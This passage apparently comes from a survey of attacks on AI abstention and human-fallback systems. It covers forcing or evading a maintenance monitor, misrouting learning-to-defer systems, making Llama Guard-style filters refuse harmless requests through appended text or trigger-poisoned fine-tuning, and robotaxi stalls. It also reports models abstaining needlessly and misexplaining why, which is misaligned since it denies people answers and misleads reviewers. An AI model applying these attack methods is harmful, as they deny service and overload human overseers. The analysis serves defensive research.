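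The study assumes that each case takes a member of staff half an hour and costs $45, so the attack costs $43 per decision. For 1,000 decisions, staff would need about 480 hours, compared with about 14 hours without the attack, when 2.7% of decisions go to them. The $43 covers only labour. The study elsewhere puts the cost of a missed engine failure at $50,000, so if one engine per 1,000 decisions failed while its case was waiting, this would add another $50 per decision.

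Arunkumar and colleagues concede that they have no defence, but reply that the attack is "loud". The agent takes no wrong action and the operator learns that something is happening, which is a real advantage over a covert attack. In another of their experiments, an attacker lowered the estimates in steps that each stayed within the tolerance. The monitor accepted the false estimates into its history, and 63.8% of readings from healthy engines led to an order for immediate maintenance. The monitor did not detect the attack on any engine before the first such order. This attacker is idealised and can set each estimate to any value within reach of the permitted changes.

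However, noticing the attack does not restore the service. The operator knows that the readings are false but does not know the true values, so someone still has to inspect the engines until the sensors are secure. The attacker also does not need to reach 96%, since a small rise is enough to overload busy staff.

The operator might also respond to a flood of abstentions by switching the monitor off, as Arunkumar and colleagues say happens to monitoring systems that raise too many nuisance alarms. Without the monitor, a fixed change to the sensor readings caused false maintenance orders for 70.2% of healthy readings, compared with 0.6% with it. Forced abstention could therefore make false acceptance more likely later, though the experiments do not test this sequence.

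Arunkumar and colleagues propose two remedies but have tested neither. One is a sequential test that raises an alarm when abstentions across the fleet are well above the clean rate. The other is a limit on the number of abstentions per engine. Once an engine reaches its limit, accepting the next implausible estimate lets the attacker cause a false acceptance, and ignoring it leaves the engine unmonitored. The researchers acknowledge that any real deployment needs a rule for this case.

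#### Choosing the tolerance

The operator can make the monitor stricter by accepting more clean abstentions. The table gives results for a history of five estimates.

| Target rate | Tolerance, in cycles | Clean abstention rate | Staff cost per clean decision | Healthy readings that a patient covert attacker can turn into false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.2 | 3.0% | $1.33 | 86.8% |
| 10% | 15.2 | 6.4% | $2.90 | 84.0% |
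| 20% | 10.8 | 16.5% | $7.44 | 77.5% |

Moving from the first row to the last increases staff time more than fivefold but hardly hinders the covert attacker. It also makes it easier to force abstentions, because a smaller shift in the estimate is enough to trigger one.

When the agent's decision departs from the fixed rule, the validator returns it to the agent once for correction instead of sending it to staff. The agent, a language model called Qwen3-14B, departed from the rule in 41% of clean queries, usually by ordering an inspection where the rule required something more definite. If the validator had sent all of these to staff, the whole system would have abstained on 46% of clean decisions. Returning them to the agent worked every time and reduced the abstention rate to the 8% caused by the monitor.

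The second attempt has a drawback when the sensor readings are false. The validator makes the agent apply the rule to the false data, although the agent's first, cautious answer would have done no harm. The sensor attack's success rate rose from 8% to 12%.

All of these results come from recorded or simulated data. The experiments assigned a cost to staff time but involved no staff, so they cannot show how staff would cope with the queue or whether they would start approving cases without reading them.

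### Sending cases to the wrong expert

A system with learned deferral can defer at the right moment and still fail by choosing the wrong expert. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the model and the experts are fixed and developers train only the rejector. For every input, the rejector scores the model and each expert, then assigns the case to the one with the highest score.

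Two attacks slightly alter the input to change who handles the case. An untargeted attack sends the case to anyone except the best choice. A targeted attack sends it to an expert the attacker has picked. For example, a specialist paid per case might have a partner outside the hospital who steers extra cases to them. Neither attack fits the usual division into forced abstention and false acceptance, because the system may defer both before and after the attack.

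The experiments used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own set of classes. The third expert had only a few classes, and the attacker knew this. The alteration affected only the rejector. The model and the experts answered as if they had seen the original image, so any loss of accuracy came from sending cases to the wrong place.

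The defence, SARD, adds a penalty to the rejector's training objective for the largest shift that a permitted change can cause in the gaps between experts' scores. For example, if the rejector gives one expert a score of 2.0 and another 1.5, an attacker who can shift the gap by 0.8 can reverse their order. The table compares SARD's accuracy with that of an earlier method by Mao and colleagues.

| Condition | Earlier method | SARD |
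|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Cases steered to the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Cases steered to the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Cases steered to the weak third expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD is 5.8 percentage points less accurate when there is no attack. By these figures, it becomes more accurate overall once about 15% of inputs are under untargeted attack, or about 10% if the attacker steers them to the weak expert. Few operators would expect that many attacks in normal use, but one who fears a short, concentrated attack might still accept the lower accuracy.

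The loss was smaller on other tasks. In an object detection test with two experts (higher scores are better), SARD scored 43.9 without an attack and 39.0 under an untargeted attack, while the older method for that task fell from 44.4 to 9.7. In house price prediction, both methods had an average error of 0.17 on unaltered data. Attacks raised it to as much as 0.41 with the older method and 0.18 with SARD.

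Montreuil and colleagues also prove that a rejector that nearly minimizes the training objective assigns cases nearly as well as possible under attack. The proof relies on some assumptions about the kinds of rejector available. It covers average performance, so it does not guarantee that any particular case goes to the right expert, and the fall from 67.0% to 49.8% shows how much an attacker can still achieve.

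The researchers warn that attackers could overwhelm an expert with cases, but their experiments measure only the accuracy of the answers. The experts are simulated, so their accuracy doesn't fall as their workload grows. With the older method, the system was still right 54.4% of the time when the attacker steered cases to the first expert. If that expert were a radiologist, the extra workload might do more harm than the wrong assignments.

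### Safety filters that block legitimate users

Providers of language models often screen requests with a *safety filter*, a separate model, such as Llama Guard, that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. Other language models learn in training to refuse harmful requests themselves. In both cases the fallback is a refusal. Most research on attacks concerns *jailbreaks*, which get harmful requests past these safeguards. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) instead studies an attacker who makes a safeguard refuse other people's harmless requests.

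The attacker has to get a short text into the victim's requests. Many programs for using language models combine what the user types with a stored template, so an attacker could alter the template through a security hole or offer a doctored one for download. Zhang and colleagues generated short texts that would not look obviously harmful to a human reader, and tested them on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refused when the text was added at the end.

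| Safeguard | Attacker knows the weights | Attacker can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | |
| GPT-3.5 | | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | | 15.5% |

About 30 characters of ordinary English letters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. The attack was less effective on long requests and when the text appeared at a random point. At random points, it blocked 53.5% of requests with the first Llama Guard and 83.5% with Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid little attention to false positives while improving the filter.

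Texts made for Llama Guard 3 also caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, but they caused GPT-4o to refuse only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons better, but they did not test this. The comparison also mixes two kinds of safeguard. Llama Guard only classifies requests, whereas GPT-4o has to answer them, and its refusals came from the model itself. Its low rate therefore does not show that a separate filter placed in front of it would resist the attack equally well.

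An attacker can also poison the examples that a company uses to adapt a model. After training on 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained a trigger sentence. The study's introduction presents this refusal as universal, but it depended on the trigger. A separate attack that used 10 examples and no trigger produced a refusal rate of 57.4%. For GPT-4o, the rates were 12.5% with the trigger and 2.3% for the attack without one.

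Zhang and colleagues tried two jailbreak defences, one of which randomly changes the text before it reaches the filter. The defences made the attack less successful, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. Inspecting the template is much simpler, because deleting the added text ends the attack. Zhang and colleagues advise users who notice many refusals to check their own software.

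The attack is less alarming than it looks from the percentages, because someone who can edit files on the victim's computer can usually stop the program from working altogether. It is useful mainly to someone who wants the failure to look like the result of an overcautious provider. These models also date from 2024 or earlier. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which included more recent commercial models in its tests, found that attackers can delay the guardrails that check AI agents' actions until the agents depending on them stall. It also found that if the check has a fixed limit, the operator must choose between letting unchecked actions through and blocking legitimate ones.

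### Abstention without an attacker

The wording of a question can also change how often a language model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding "unknown" as a third option to logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) chose "unknown" for 34.5% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of the questions in one of the two datasets. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, the extra option had little effect.

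When the researchers replaced "unknown" with an unrelated word such as "cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the extra option and repeated the questions the models had abstained on, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models had abstained on questions they could answer.

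This is true of some of the questions, but guessing between "true" and "false" would already give 50%. A model that knew the answer to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 67%. The fall in accuracy also overstates the harm, because it counts every abstention as an error. Averaging the published results over the three models and two datasets gives a different impression:

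| Measure | Without the extra option | With the extra option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 79% | 59% |
| Coverage | 100% | 65% |
| Selective risk | 21% | 9% |

The selective risk would have stayed at about 21% if the models had abstained at random. The extra option therefore caused many needless abstentions, but the models still abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on the fallback.

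A person who takes over such a case may also receive a misleading explanation. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they could not answer or because the question had no answer. The models gave the second reason in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had an answer. A reviewer who believed this might close the case instead of trying to solve it.

All three models are small, inexpensive versions, and Ling and colleagues found that the effect is weaker in larger models. A harmless edit to a prompt can raise the abstention rate as much as an attack would, which makes it hard for an operator to detect forced abstention. The clean abstention rate is a useful baseline only for the exact wording the operator used to measure it.

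## Incidents involving deployed systems

### Traffic cones on driverless cars

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the hood, much as Wan and colleagues had stopped simulated cars with cardboard boxes. The group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed a plan to let Waymo and Cruise run paid services throughout the city at all hours. The California Public Utilities Commission was about to vote on the plan, and later approved it.

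A reporter for Mission Local (2023) spent a Saturday night with activists who were immobilizing driverless cars in San Francisco with traffic cones. The activists waited with their bicycles where the cars often passed and looked for ones without passengers to put cones on. They stopped three cars that night, and once approached a Waymo whose dark windows hid an angry passenger. On their busiest night that week they stopped cars about ten times, sometimes the same car more than once. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports "dozens" of incidents over a few months.

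According to KQED, Waymo said it had a permit for 250 cars and ran about 100 at a time. Cruise ran 100 by day and 300 by night, until the state made it halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. With about 400 cars from the two companies out at night, ten stops would have affected at most 2.5% of them. This fits Cruise's statement to Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, that the protest had little impact on its fleet.

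A car with a cone on it stays stopped until someone removes the cone. The activists said company crews could arrive within ten minutes, but their estimate is weak evidence of how long the cars stayed in the road, because the activists often rode away once a car had stopped.

Waymo called the activists' understanding of its cars "incorrect", described the protest as vandalism, and said it would notify the police. Cruise said obstructing its cars risked causing congestion. SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023) pointed out that neither company confirmed or denied that a cone stops a car.

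It is still unclear why the cones worked. Mission Local states that the cars treat a cone as a sign of an emergency and stop by design. The activists' theory, according to a press report quoted by Schneier (2023) in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, is that the cone partly blocks the laser scanner on the roof. Kerr says in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones* that the cone confuses the sensors, but later calls the reason unclear.

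The remedy depends on how the cone affects the car. If the cone blocks a sensor, the car has lost part of its view, and the engineers would have to move the sensor or add another. If the software recognises the cone, the activists are giving a false signal that anyone can give, and the engineers could perhaps train the software to treat a cone on the car's own hood differently from one on the road.

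Stopping is a sensible response to an unexplained object on the hood. Brad Templeton, commenting on Schneier's post, called it a feature of cars designed to be very cautious in their first years. A human driver would stop too, but would then get out and remove the cone. A driverless car depends on a person who may be several streets away, so ending the interruption takes much more effort than causing it.

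### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later, explains that the company introduced these checks early on out of caution and that they had worked in smaller outages.

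The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 PM | Some signals go dark; the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down; some cars wait at junctions |
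| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service and tries to park the cars or bring them back |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account, testifying that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. She also described gridlock "just as the city went dark", which could mean the power cut or nightfall. Sunset there is at around 5 PM in late December, so the two accounts may be closer than they seem.

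Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car. A summary by the county transportation authority, the SFCTA, says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

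The figure of 1,593 is an imperfect measure of the backlog because, as Waymo points out, it includes stops caused by congestion and by other drivers. According to a footnote in the filing, being certain in every case whether a car needed the help it received would require an expert to review each stop by hand. A fleet operator therefore cannot easily count needless abstentions, even among the stops it has recorded.

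#### How the human fallback filled up

Waymo's assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars uncertain within the same hour. The connection takes a quarter of a second or less in each direction, so the delay presumably came from waiting for a free assistant.

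Before Waymo published its explanation, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the outage might have cut the wireless link, the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account suggests that the queue was overloaded, but leaves open whether poor management made it worse. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste an assistant's time on a car that is still blocked.

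A car that cannot reach a remote assistant needs another fallback. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that several had designed their cars to stop, typically at the side of the road, if they could not reach an assistant in time. On 20 December some Waymos waited at junctions instead. According to Smith, a car that waits for help in a live lane where a human driver would not stop arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that can always reach safety on its own.

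#### The hearing and the software changes

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA's summary, at least three Waymos hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually, including at least two that first responders moved.

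Carroll testified that her department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one staff member had been on hold for 53 minutes. The hotline is supposed to help when a car is stuck, but the same event overloaded both the hotline and the remote assistants. Carroll objected that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company, which could delay their response to life-threatening emergencies. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood complained that the city has no power to regulate Waymo.

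KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, conceded that "we did not perform well". He said Waymo had not suspended service immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when they would have more capacity to respond.

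Waymo has made two changes relevant to the backlog. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces confirmation requests. It also has an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The alert resembles the fleet-wide alarm that Arunkumar and colleagues proposed but did not test, and it might have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension.

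Marking a region has much the same effect as lowering a confidence threshold. The cars stop less often, but a person checks fewer of their decisions. An attacker who could set the marker falsely might remove some of these checks, though there is no evidence that anyone has tried. The marker also doesn't prevent surges with other causes, which would still require enough assistants to handle them.

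Two safety experts considered the failure foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California loses power "all the time" and that this was "not an edge case". The other, Philip Koopman, recommended mock disaster drills with city officials.

The blackout involved no attacker, but it shows that a human fallback can reach its limit within hours. An attacker trying to cause the same overload would have to trigger uncertainty in hundreds of cars at once. The cone protesters' method would be hard to scale this way because they had to reach each car by bicycle.

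### Other stops, and failures to stop

Many robotaxis also stopped simultaneously in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the outage affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis, many of which stopped in the middle of the road. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, adds that nobody was hurt. The case is weak evidence about reliability mechanisms because "system failure" could describe a broken server, a faulty update or a safety mechanism that stopped every car.

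In a few incidents, people used the cautious programming of driverless cars against their passengers. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo* page describes a September 2024 case in which two men stood in front of a taxi in San Francisco and demanded a passenger's contact details. The database's *Two Passengers Report Feeling Trapped in Waymo Car During Sensor Obstruction* describes a man who blocked a car's sensors for several minutes while Waymo's support staff advised the couple to stay inside. According to the OECD's AI-generated *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), attackers hostile to AI targeted cars whose cautious programming kept them from driving away.

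These cases do not fit the definition of forced abstention well, because a car that stops for a person in its path is behaving correctly. The attackers relied on the car stopping. Programming it to drive on would help a threatened passenger but endanger any pedestrian the software mistook for an attacker.

Cars have also kept driving when they should have stopped. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) mentions a passenger who escaped through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. After several such incidents, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars and restricted its service in severe weather. Senator Markey's office describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Federal investigators traced the failure to the human fallback, a remote assistant who had given the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator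 that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The assistant made a mistake in this case, but an attacker who could mislead an assistant might cause the same kind of error.

### The state of the incident record

The best-known collection of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, which the US research organisation MITRE maintains. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 68 case studies in it, some of which are demonstrations by security researchers rather than real attacks. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) announced a website where organisations can report and share incidents, and MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes work to speed up such reports.

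One ATLAS case comes close to false acceptance in a deployed system. A MITRE fact sheet describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system that led to losses of over $77 million. Face recognition systems usually accept a match when its similarity score passes a threshold, so the attackers probably produced false matches that scored above it. However, the damage was financial, and the system was not safety-critical.

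None of these incidents is known to have involved a manipulated confidence score in a safety-critical system. Apart from the tax fraud, all involved robotaxis. The evidence comes from news coverage, company statements, a city hearing, a Senate office's investigation, two incident databases and MITRE's descriptions of ATLAS. It does not cover hospitals, factories, language-model services or most of the individual ATLAS cases, so it may well miss a documented attack.

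Such an attack could also easily go unrecorded. The cone protests are well documented because the protesters wanted publicity and posted videos. A competitor or an extortionist would have good reason to keep quiet, and a car that stops for no visible reason just looks overcautious. False acceptance is also hard to recognise, because it looks like an ordinary error unless someone has kept the confidence scores and can compare them with those for an unaltered input.

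Outsiders rarely see the data that might reveal a pattern. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote assistants intervene. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld its stoppage figures at a regulatory conference on 9 January. The company disclosed them three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality for such data in its regular reports.

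Reporting rules leave further gaps. California's regulator does not count stops of less than two minutes as stoppage events, so an attacker could cause many brief hesitations without any being counted. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses as well, but the bill failed.
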